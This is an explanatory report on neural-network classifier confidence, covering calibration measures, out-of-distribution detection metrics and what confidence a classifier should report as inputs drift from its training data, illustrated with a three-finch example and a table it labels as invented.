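# Classifier Confidence from Familiar to Unfamiliar Inputs: Calibration, Soft Targets and Detection

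## Basic concepts of confidence, calibration and detection

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they output both a class and a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the chance that the class is right. Research on calibration examines whether this number matches how often the network is right. Out-of-distribution detection uses the number, or some other score, to pick out inputs unlike the training data.

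A network trained to classify photographs of three finches, the goldfinch, the siskin and the greenfinch, always answers with one of those three names. Suppose a user gives it four pictures: a sharp photograph of a goldfinch, an out-of-focus photograph of the same bird, a serin (a small yellow finch that looks much like a siskin but was not among the training classes), and a parked car. The network can classify both goldfinch pictures correctly, though blur makes the second harder, but any answer it gives for the serin or the car will be wrong. The only sign of a possible error is the confidence score attached to each answer.

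### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k. Suppose the sharp goldfinch produces logits of 4 for goldfinch, 1 for siskin and 0 for greenfinch. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and their sum is 58.3, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they add up to more than 1 because of rounding). The network predicts "goldfinch" with a confidence of 0.94. Confidence in this sense is the largest of the probabilities, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

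Because of the exponential, modest changes in the logits have a large effect on confidence. If blur lowers the goldfinch logit from 4 to 2 and leaves the others alone, confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.67. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 also give 0.94, even though all three are far lower than the original logits. Since the probabilities must add up to 1 over the three finches, the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The closest it can come is an even spread, which gives a confidence of one third. With 200 classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.005.

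### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the predictions it makes at 0.80, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because a photograph either shows a goldfinch or it doesn't. Calibration also depends on the population of inputs, so a network can be calibrated on sharp photographs but not on blurred ones.

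Confidence varies continuously, and in a finite test set hardly any two predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

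ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Take 100 predictions. The network makes 50 of them at 0.95 and gets 90% right, and makes the other 50 at 0.70 and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, each bin carries half the weight, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075.

The ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. If 80% of the predictions at 0.70 in the example were right, the gap in that bin would still be 0.10, but from too little confidence, and the ECE would stay at 0.075. Putting all 100 predictions into one wide bin would then give an average confidence of 0.825, an accuracy of 0.85 and an ECE of only 0.025, without changing any prediction. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, count this dependence on binning as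 a major limitation of the ECE and note that it also makes the measure sensitive to small test sets.

A 2005 study showed that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that this was no longer so by 2017. They measured ECE with 15 bins. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer LeNet of 1990s design had an ECE of 4.85%, against 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, a 50-layer ResNet had an ECE of 9.19%, which temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction to the logits, reduced to 1.85%.

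Their explanation starts from the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower this loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse. Calibration was also worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training) or had little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the problem. The finding is somewhat dated. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks, and those fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks with broad prior training, were consistently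 better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

The Brier score does without bins. For a single prediction it is the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth:

BS = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)²

with y_k equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The sharp goldfinch scores about 0.007. If the bird had been a siskin, the same probabilities would have scored 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means, as Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out, that its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true class probabilities. A forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating.

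A good Brier score takes more than calibration, though. Weather forecasters have long split it into parts, and Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, gives the version for events with two outcomes:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The three parts can be computed for the first set of 100 predictions, with "the prediction is right" as the event. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.006. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracies of the two bins, 0.90 and 0.60, and the overall accuracy of 0.75, here 0.0225. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The Brier score is therefore 0.006 − 0.0225 + 0.1875 = 0.171. Miscalibration adds only 0.006 to the score, so someone who looked at the Brier score alone could easily overlook an ECE of 0.075.

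### Known classes that look different, and unknown classes

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD) in the broad sense, but that term covers both the blurred goldfinch and the car, which call for different responses.

The blurred goldfinch is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. Roschewitz and colleagues study such shifts between mammography scanners and between staining protocols for tissue slides. The background can also shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) discusses *Waterbirds*, a dataset of bird photographs pasted into new scenery. The serin and the car are cases of semantic shift, in which the input belongs to none of the known classes. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a medical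 example in *SmoothOperator*, a diagnostic tool for five skin conditions that has to classify a sixth as one of the five.

Papers on detection usually reserve "OOD" for semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, counts covariate-shifted images as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog and a classifier should still recognise it. Rarity alone doesn't make an input OOD either. An albino goldfinch is an outlier but still a goldfinch, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that outliers may come from sparse regions of the training distribution.

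Unknown classes also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones, from near-OOD, like the serin, to far-OOD, like the car. For a network with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which are animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues treat other everyday objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) grades birds more finely, using labelled attributes such as a hooked bill to measure how much an unknown species has in common with the known ones.

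Papers draw the boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs differently. *COOkeD* (2025) calls inputs near-OOD if they differ from the training data only in class, and far-OOD if they also differ markedly in appearance. Zhang and colleagues found no workable division by meaning for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because the groups were defined by difficulty.

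### Detection by a threshold

The simplest detector compares a score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the input and returns the predicted class; otherwise it returns "unknown". Suppose the score is confidence, and four photographs of known finch species get 0.98, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.60, while three photographs of unknown species get 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.80 accepts three of the known photographs and one of the unknown. A threshold of 0.50 accepts all four known photographs but also two of the unknown.

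AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The seven photographs form twelve pairs of one known and one unknown bird, and the known bird scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 83%.

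A working system has to use one threshold. Researchers usually compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, and TNR95 is the share it correctly rejects, so the two add up to 100%. If a threshold of 0.62 accepts 950 of 1,000 known birds and 200 of 500 unknown ones, FPR95 is 40% and TNR95 is 60%.

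Papers differ over which group they treat as "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *In or Out?* (2023) use ID inputs, as in the definitions above, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes the false positive rate. When OOD inputs are positive, this rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it detects 95% of the OOD inputs. False positive rates are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same convention.

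The use of softmax confidence as a standard baseline goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Although they did not trust confidence as a probability, they noticed that it tends to be lower for wrong predictions and OOD inputs than for correct predictions, often by enough to help detect them. A network trained on CIFAR-10 separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and one trained on CIFAR-100 reached 91%. Results were much weaker when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, confidence separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 61%.

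The baseline remains a useful point of comparison. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which covers about 40 methods, plain confidence on ImageNet reaches an AUROC of 76.0% for near-OOD inputs and 85.2% for far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100 it does better on near-OOD inputs (80.3%) than on far-OOD inputs (77.8%), so inputs further from the known classes are not always easier to detect.

### Why calibration and detection are different properties

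Calibration depends on the values of the scores and AUROC only on their order, a distinction that Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, build into a general account of how to evaluate classifiers. Square all seven confidences in the finch example. The known bird at 0.60 drops to 0.36 and the unknown one at 0.90 to 0.81, but whichever bird of a pair scored higher before still does. The AUROC remains 83%, while any agreement between confidence and accuracy is gone. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) states the general rule: a strictly increasing function of the score leaves AUROC exactly as it was, whereas the Brier score can rise, fall or stay put. (The rule covers changes to the confidence itself. Temperature scaling acts on the logits, before the softmax, and can reorder inputs.)

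An experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel shows the same thing in a real network. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence on the noise was 91%. That figure makes no sense as a probability of being right, but the AUROC between real digits and noise was still 90%, because the real digits usually scored even higher.

A classifier can be calibrated and still be useless as a detector. Suppose a finch network gets 80% of known birds right and assigns every picture a confidence of 0.80. Its ECE on known birds is zero, but the goldfinch, the serin and the car all get the same score, so the AUROC is 50% and any threshold accepts everything or rejects everything. Manokhin included a predictor of this type in a comparison of 21 classifiers on 30 two-class tasks. It always outputs the overall frequency of the positive class, and it ranked best on calibration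 and last on AUROC. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious way to get the same result. If the confidence of every "malignant" prediction is set to the accuracy that such predictions had on earlier data, and likewise for "benign", calibration looks good, but the confidence no longer helps anyone tell a correct "malignant" from a mistaken one.

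Resin found this kind of damage in published recalibration results. An earlier study had recommended a variant of histogram binning because it gave the lowest calibration error. Histogram binning replaces all the probabilities in a bin with the event frequency observed there. Resin also looked at accuracy and found that, averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-100, the miscalibration part of the Brier score had fallen by about nine tenths, but accuracy had fallen from 77.5% to 48.3%.

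A network can also separate known from unknown inputs perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the finch network gives known birds confidences around 0.55 but gets 95% of them right, and gives every unknown picture a confidence below 0.45. A threshold of 0.50 then separates known from unknown perfectly, for an AUROC of 100%, but the ECE on known birds is about 0.40. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a similar result for models that separate patients with chronic kidney disease from patients without it. All five models reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the test patients, but one of them, a logistic regression, had an ECE of 0.345. Most of its probabilities were above 0.5, so it labelled most of the healthy patients as ill. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from old probabilities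 to new ones, reduced the ECE to 0.022. These figures are rough because there were only 61 test patients, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

That repair worked because the ordering was already right. Manokhin therefore recommends focusing on separation during training, because calibration can be corrected afterwards. In his comparison, XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, separated the classes well but was badly calibrated. A later correction lowered its average miscalibration statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, below the 1.96 threshold for significant miscalibration, while AUROC fell by 0.6%. The statistic mainly compares the average probability with the average outcome, so it may miss errors that cancel out. This kind of correction cannot make the predictor that gives every input the same probability separate the classes, because inputs with equal scores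 still have equal scores after correction.

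## Deciding what confidence a classifier should report as inputs move away from its training data

If people read confidence as a probability, the right value depends on what has changed about the input. For the out-of-focus goldfinch, confidence can match how often the network is right about such pictures. The serin and the car have no correct label on the list, so researchers have to choose what the number should mean before they can check whether it is calibrated.

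### When the classes stay the same

Covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of the inputs, but not p(y|x), the relation between an input and its label. Calibration still means that confidence matches accuracy, but accuracy is now measured on the new inputs. If the finch network gets 94% of sharp photographs right and 70% of blurred ones, its confidence should average 0.94 on the sharp photographs and 0.70 on the blurred ones.

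Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, distort test images at ten increasing strengths and check whether confidence matches accuracy at each one. Where a distortion pushes accuracy on handwritten digits below 20%, they treat the images as truly out-of-distribution and expect confidence near that of a random guess, which is 0.10 for ten digits. A network that guesses among ten equally common classes is right one time in ten, so at this end of the range a uniform output is also calibrated.

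A shift can lower accuracy without harming calibration, as long as confidence falls with it. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, worked out exactly when calibration survives. They start from the fact that accuracy at a given confidence s is an average:

P(right | confidence = s) = average of P(right | x) over the inputs x with confidence s

Covariate shift changes how common each input x is but not P(right | x), the chance that the classifier is right on x. Accuracy among inputs with confidence score s therefore stays the same if and only if the average of P(right | x) over those inputs stays the same. This can happen even when the old and new inputs differ overall.

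Suppose half the finch photographs the network classifies with 0.80 confidence are front-lit and half are backlit, and it gets 90% of the front-lit ones and 70% of the backlit ones right. Its average accuracy on them is 80%, so it is calibrated at 0.80. A new site may supply far more backlit pictures without changing this, as long as they still make up half the pictures at 0.80. If they make up three quarters, accuracy at 0.80 drops to 75%.

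Dong and his co-authors give an example in which the input is a single number x. Training inputs follow a normal distribution centred on −0.5, and new inputs follow one centred on 0.5. The classifier's score for class 1 is 1 − x²/4, while the true probability of class 1 is 1 − |x|/2 (for x between −2 and 2). Neither formula depends on the sign of x, so a score of 0.75 comes from x = 1 or x = −1, and the true probability is 0.5 at both. At that score, the classifier is too confident by 0.25 both before and after the shift, so the condition preserves bad calibration as well as good.

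Calibration can survive covariate shift in principle, but we shouldn't assume that it has, because real shifts can make it much worse. Dong and colleagues calibrated a 20-layer ResNet on two collections of digit images and measured an ECE of 1.54% on those collections, against 16.2% on a third. A large vision transformer's ECE rose from 1.47% on ImageNet photographs to 55.8% on sketches of the same thousand classes.

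Calibration is more likely to survive a shift in inputs if it holds within groups. If the finch network reported 0.90 on front-lit pictures and 0.70 on backlit ones, and these matched its accuracy on each, a change in their proportions would not harm its calibration. Multicalibration extends this idea to a large collection of groups, which may overlap. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a condition for multicalibration to carry over to new data. Reweighting a group by the density ratio, which is how much more common each input has become, must give another group in the collection. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a boosting method if functions in the chosen collection can approximate the density ratio well. Multicalibration protects only against shifts that the groups can describe, so a collection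 that ignores lighting gives no protection against a change in lighting.

### When no listed class is correct

The finch network's accuracy on the serin is zero whichever class it predicts, but its confidence cannot fall below one third. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score, which measures how well the best-fitting known class fits compared with the other known classes, not whether any of them fits well enough. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, a detector based on this score accepted 16.3% of all unknown birds, but 44.2% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. Since such a detector accepts the highest scores first, about 37% of the unknown birds must have had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

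Everyone agrees that this confidence is too high, but the correct value is a matter of convention. The most common choice is a uniform output, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) accordingly uses two definitions of calibration. Confidence should match accuracy on ID data, and the output should be highly uncertain over the K classes on OOD data.

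*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced training on a separate set of outliers, keeps a single definition of calibration and counts every OOD prediction as an error, because the true label isn't among the network's classes. The ideal confidence for an unknown input is then zero, which no softmax output can reach. If a ten-class network gives a uniform output for 500 unknown pictures, all 500 fall into one bin with a confidence of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0, so the ECE is 0.10. With K classes, it is 1/K. A network can therefore follow the uniform convention exactly and still be miscalibrated under this definition.

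Counting unknown inputs as errors also makes the right confidence depend on how many of them the network receives. Suppose the finch network gives 100 known birds a confidence of 0.80 and gets 80 right. If 25 unknown birds also receive 0.80, accuracy at that confidence falls to 80 out of 125, or 64%. With 100 unknown birds, it falls to 40%. The 2018 paper tests on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, and its calibration figures apply to that mix.

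The same paper proposes a simple remedy for the floor, which is to rescale confidence so that 1/K becomes zero and 1 stays at 1:

rescaled confidence = (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

It measures the effect with the root mean square calibration error, which is like the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers, rescaling lowered the error from 9.3% to 6.7%. For CIFAR-100, where the floor is only 0.01, the error fell from 8.2% to 8.1%. Rescaling doesn't affect AUROC. Its disadvantage is that it also lowers confidence on known inputs. With three classes, a well-calibrated confidence of 0.80 on a finch picture drops to 0.70.

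In *Unified Uncertainty Calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) add a "none of these" class to the K known classes. They give every unknown input this label and measure calibration error over all K + 1 labels. Answers of "none of these" at 0.90 confidence are calibrated if 90% of those inputs are unknown. A plain threshold is badly calibrated by this standard because the system rejects inputs with 100% confidence. For example, if a finch detector rejects 100 pictures and 40 of them show known birds, its "none of these" answers have 100% confidence but are right only 60% of the time.

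The extra class also separates doubt about which known class an input belongs to from doubt about whether it belongs to any of them. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz imagine a classifier for cows and camels whose third output is the extra class. An output of (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) fits a picture of one of the two animals that is too blurry to identify, and (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) fits a screwdriver. Without the third number, both pictures would get low confidence. That number is hard to estimate because there are usually no examples of the unknown classes that will appear later. In the experiments of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, networks with an extra class were also worse than ordinary networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

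### The mixture rule

Many inputs are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, derive a target for them from the law of total probability. Let q be the probability that an input x is in-distribution. Then

p(y|x) = q · p(y|x, in) + (1 − q) · p(y|x, out)

This equation holds for any pair of distributions. Its last factor is the probability of each known class for an input from outside, and Meinke and Hein remark that it may seem strange to have one at all. They reason that outside inputs typically have nothing to do with the task, so they set it to 1/K for every class:

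p(y|x) = q · p(y|x, in) + (1 − q)/K

With ten classes, an input that would get a confidence of 0.95 if it were certainly in-distribution gets 0.95 when q = 1, 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525 when q = 0.5, and 0.10 when q = 0. The predicted class doesn't change as long as q is above zero, because the rule multiplies all the class probabilities by the same number and then adds the same amount to each.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula from the training loss for a network trained on labelled ID inputs and on outliers with a uniform target. If a share q of the training examples at a given x are ID inputs and the remaining 1 − q are outliers, the average target at x is the mixture above. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the output equals the average target, so an ideal network with unlimited data would learn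 this formula, with q defined by the outliers in its training set. This is not independent evidence for the 1/K term, since the training targets already contain it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that with a "none of these" class, the ideal output gives each known class q · p(y|x, in) and the extra class 1 − q. This removes the floor. The table below compares the conventions for ten classes and an ID confidence of 0.95, assuming the 0.95 is calibrated.

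| q | Mixture rule | Mixture rule, rescaled | Largest known-class probability with a "none of these" class | Chance that the named class is right, if unknown inputs count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.944 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If unknown inputs count as errors, the mixture rule is too confident by (1 − q)/K, and rescaling it makes confidence slightly too low. Only adding an extra class for unknown inputs gives each known class its exact probability of being right. These differences are large with three finch classes and hardly matter with a thousand classes.

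The rule also combines uncertainty about which known class applies and uncertainty about whether the input is OOD into one number. A confidence of 0.525 can come from a clear picture with q = 0.5, or from a picture that certainly shows a known class but for which the network splits its probability almost evenly between two classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes this its main objection to detectors based on confidence. The 0.525 can still be a correct forecast under the uniform convention, but nobody can recover q from the confidence alone.

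### The worst-case argument for uniform output

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger reason for the 1/K term than the input being unrelated to the task. The paper introduces SNGP, a type of network designed to account for distance from the training data, and treats prediction as a game against nature. The model chooses class probabilities, and nature then chooses the true label probabilities to make the model's score as bad as possible. The data limit nature's choice inside the training region, but nothing limits it outside that region.

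The Brier score shows how the argument works. If class j is the true one, the score is

1 − 2p_j + Σ_k p_k²

In the worst case, the true class is the one with the smallest probability, which is at most 1/K. The sum of the squared probabilities is at least 1/K. The worst-case Brier score is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, and only the uniform output achieves that value. For the three finches, a uniform output scores 0.67 whichever finch is correct. An output of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 scores 0.06 if the first class is correct and 1.46 otherwise. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a family of scores that also includes the log score. It does not hold for the ECE, which is not strictly proper and gives many different outputs the same best worst-case score.

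Combined with the model's own predictions inside the training region, this gives the mixture rule again. The proof assumes, though, that the true label is always one of the K labels, which limits how well it applies to real detection. For the serin, all three finch labels are wrong. The argument is a reason to hedge between known classes on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't establish that one third is the right confidence for a bird outside those classes.

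The proof also splits the total risk into a part inside the training region and a part outside, which works only if the two regions don't overlap. Each input is then either inside or outside, so q is 1 or 0. A value such as 0.5 can still describe uncertainty about which region the input is in, but the proof assumes the probability of being inside and doesn't derive how it should change with distance from the training data.

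Unfamiliar inputs are rarely the worst case that the uniform strategy guards against. In a footnote to the longer version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) call the strategy conservative. It assumes that the true class is always as different as possible from the predicted one, as when a patient has another cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They accept that a non-uniform output can be sensible for a pickup truck if the network has a class for "truck" but none for "pickup truck". By the same reasoning, a classifier shown a serin might reasonably put more probability on "siskin" than on "goldfinch", at least if the user wants to know which known bird the serin most resembles.

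### How fast confidence should fall

Everything now depends on q. Bayes' rule expresses it through two densities, p(x|in) and p(x|out), which describe how common an input like x is among ID and OOD inputs:

q = r / (r + λ), with r = p(x|in) / p(x|out) and λ = P(out) / P(in)

Here r is the density ratio and λ is the number of OOD inputs for each ID input. If the two kinds of input are equally frequent and x is nine times as common among ID inputs as among OOD inputs, q = 0.9, and an ID confidence of 0.95 over ten classes becomes 0.865. If x is instead nine times as common among OOD inputs, q = 0.1 and the confidence becomes 0.185.

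Confidence should fall gradually where both densities are substantial and their ratio changes slowly. In one example, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, OOD inputs follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2, and both are equally frequent. As x goes from 0.5 to 1.5, q falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and confidence from 0.72 to 0.33. If the OOD mean is 6 instead, the distributions barely overlap, and confidence falls much more steeply around x = 3, from 0.91 at 2.5 to 0.14 at 3.5.

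When ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, confidence should drop fully from its ID value to its OOD value. For example, if ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 and OOD inputs between 2 and 3, confidence should be 0.95 throughout the first interval and 0.10 throughout the second. Between the intervals, both densities are zero, so the formula for q is undefined. Calibration doesn't require any particular confidence there either, because no inputs occur there. Making confidence decline smoothly across the gap is a design choice that may be a sensible precaution.

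The finch pictures include both situations. A distant yellowish bird with its head hidden might be a siskin or a serin, so an intermediate q is right for it. No pictures are similarly ambiguous between goldfinches and parked cars. The right q for the sharp close-up of a serin is harder to decide. An experienced birdwatcher could rule out the siskin, so sharp photographs of the two species hardly overlap, but the network may have discarded the details that distinguish them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a similar case. An 18-layer ResNet trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs so much like cats that a detector based on distance between representations reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. If the system has only the representation to go on, an intermediate q is right for both cats and dogs, even though anybody can tell the animals apart.

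Gradual decline is therefore correct under some conditions, but calibration alone never determines its rate. Let t run from 0 to 1, with an ID density of 2(1 − t) and an OOD density of 2t. If both kinds of input are equally frequent, q, the probability that an input is ID, equals 1 − t, and confidence falls in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.10. If OOD inputs are three times as frequent as ID inputs, confidence follows a curve instead. At the halfway point, q is then 0.25 rather than 0.5, and confidence is 0.31 rather than 0.525. Mixture outlier exposure lowers its target in proportion to the outlier's share of a blended image, so it is calibrated only if q falls in that same proportion.

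The choice of OOD distribution matters just as much. Meinke and Hein consider uniform noise as a reference but choose a collection of 80 million small images to stand in for all possible pictures. A serin photograph looks far more like a finch photograph than like noise, so q is close to 1 when noise is the reference, but it would be far lower if the reference were photographs of other small birds. They also fix λ at 1 in their experiments, although they say that in principle it should reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are.

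An input's distance from the training data doesn't determine how quickly confidence should fall. Liu and colleagues call a network distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of that distance, and both a straight line and a steep S-shaped curve meet that definition.

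## Measuring confidence at increasing distances from the training data

One test set isn't enough to check a classifier's confidence, because distance from the training data alone doesn't determine how confident it should be. Researchers run the trained classifier on a series of test sets increasingly far from its training data and compare confidence with accuracy on each. This follows Tomani and Buettner's definition of the task, in which inputs drift gradually until they are truly out-of-distribution.

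### Building the series

For the finch network, the series starts with clean held-out photographs of the three known species. The second stage adds artificial corruption, such as blur or noise, to the same photographs at severities 1 to 5, so any change in the results comes from the corruption and not from a different mix of birds. The third stage uses natural shifts, such as new photographs of the three species from another country or camera type. The series ends with unknown classes, first near-OOD inputs such as the serin and then far-OOD inputs such as the car.

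For ImageNet classifiers, most of the series already exists. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected with the original labelling protocol, ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the known classes. ImageNet-A contains pictures that people can classify but a 50-layer ResNet misclassified. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used all four to compare 180 models. It also set aside a fifth of the clean ImageNet validation images to fit a temperature, and left out the corrupted copies of those images when testing on ImageNet-C.

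Where the classes are known, five numbers describe each step: accuracy, mean confidence, the signed gap between them, the ECE and the Brier score. The signed gap is

signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. The ECE doesn't distinguish between the two. It is never smaller than the size of the signed gap, and it is larger when some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident.

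Inputs from unknown classes have no correct label, so researchers report the AUROC and the full distribution of confidence, usually as a histogram. The mean alone would hide how much confidence varies between inputs. If the mean confidence on serins is 0.60, every serin may have scored about 0.60, or half may have scored 0.85 and half 0.35. With a threshold of 0.80, the network would reject all the serins in the first case and accept half of them in the second.

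Some studies also report the entropy of the output:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when the output is uniform. It can distinguish outputs with equal confidence. For three finches, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe the finch network on test sets of 1,000 photographs each, with severities 2 and 4 omitted. The ECE uses two bins of equal size, and the AUROC compares each unknown set with the clean photographs.

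| Test set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | Share with confidence of 0.90 or more | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.94 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 65% | – |
| Severity 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 60% | – |
| Severity 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 45% | – |
| Severity 5 | 0.52 | 0.78 | +0.26 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 25% | – |
| Natural shift | 0.72 | 0.87 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 50% | – |
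| Near-OOD | – | 0.80 | – | – | – | 35% | 74% |
| Far-OOD | – | 0.62 | – | – | – | 8% | 92% |

The network is slightly underconfident on clean photographs. At severity 1 it is still miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.04, but the signed gap is zero because overconfidence in the more confident half of the predictions cancels underconfidence in the other half. Mean confidence is 0.97 and accuracy 0.93 in the more confident half, and mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy 0.85 in the other.

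Between the clean photographs and severity 5, accuracy drops by 0.42 but confidence drops by only 0.14, a third as much as it should. At severity 5 the network still classifies about half the finches correctly, but its Brier score is 0.71, worse than the 0.67 it would get by giving every class the same probability.

Accuracy under the natural shift is close to accuracy at severity 3, but the gap is 50% larger. A correction fitted to the corrupted photographs would therefore leave the network overconfident on the natural ones.

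In the near-OOD row, unknown small birds get a higher mean confidence than known birds at severity 5, and more of them reach 0.90. The row's AUROC of 74% does not reflect this problem. A threshold low enough to accept most of the badly corrupted goldfinches would probably accept most of the serins too.

### The benchmark that set the pattern

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then corrupted each test set in 16 ways at five intensities, producing 80 versions of each. They also rotated handwritten digits or shifted them sideways by increasing amounts. In a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

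Their text experiment used newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The researchers trained the network on ten topics and tested it on the other ten and on text from an unrelated collection. They called the other ten topics "shifted", but in this report's terms those topics are near-OOD, because the network has no correct label for them.

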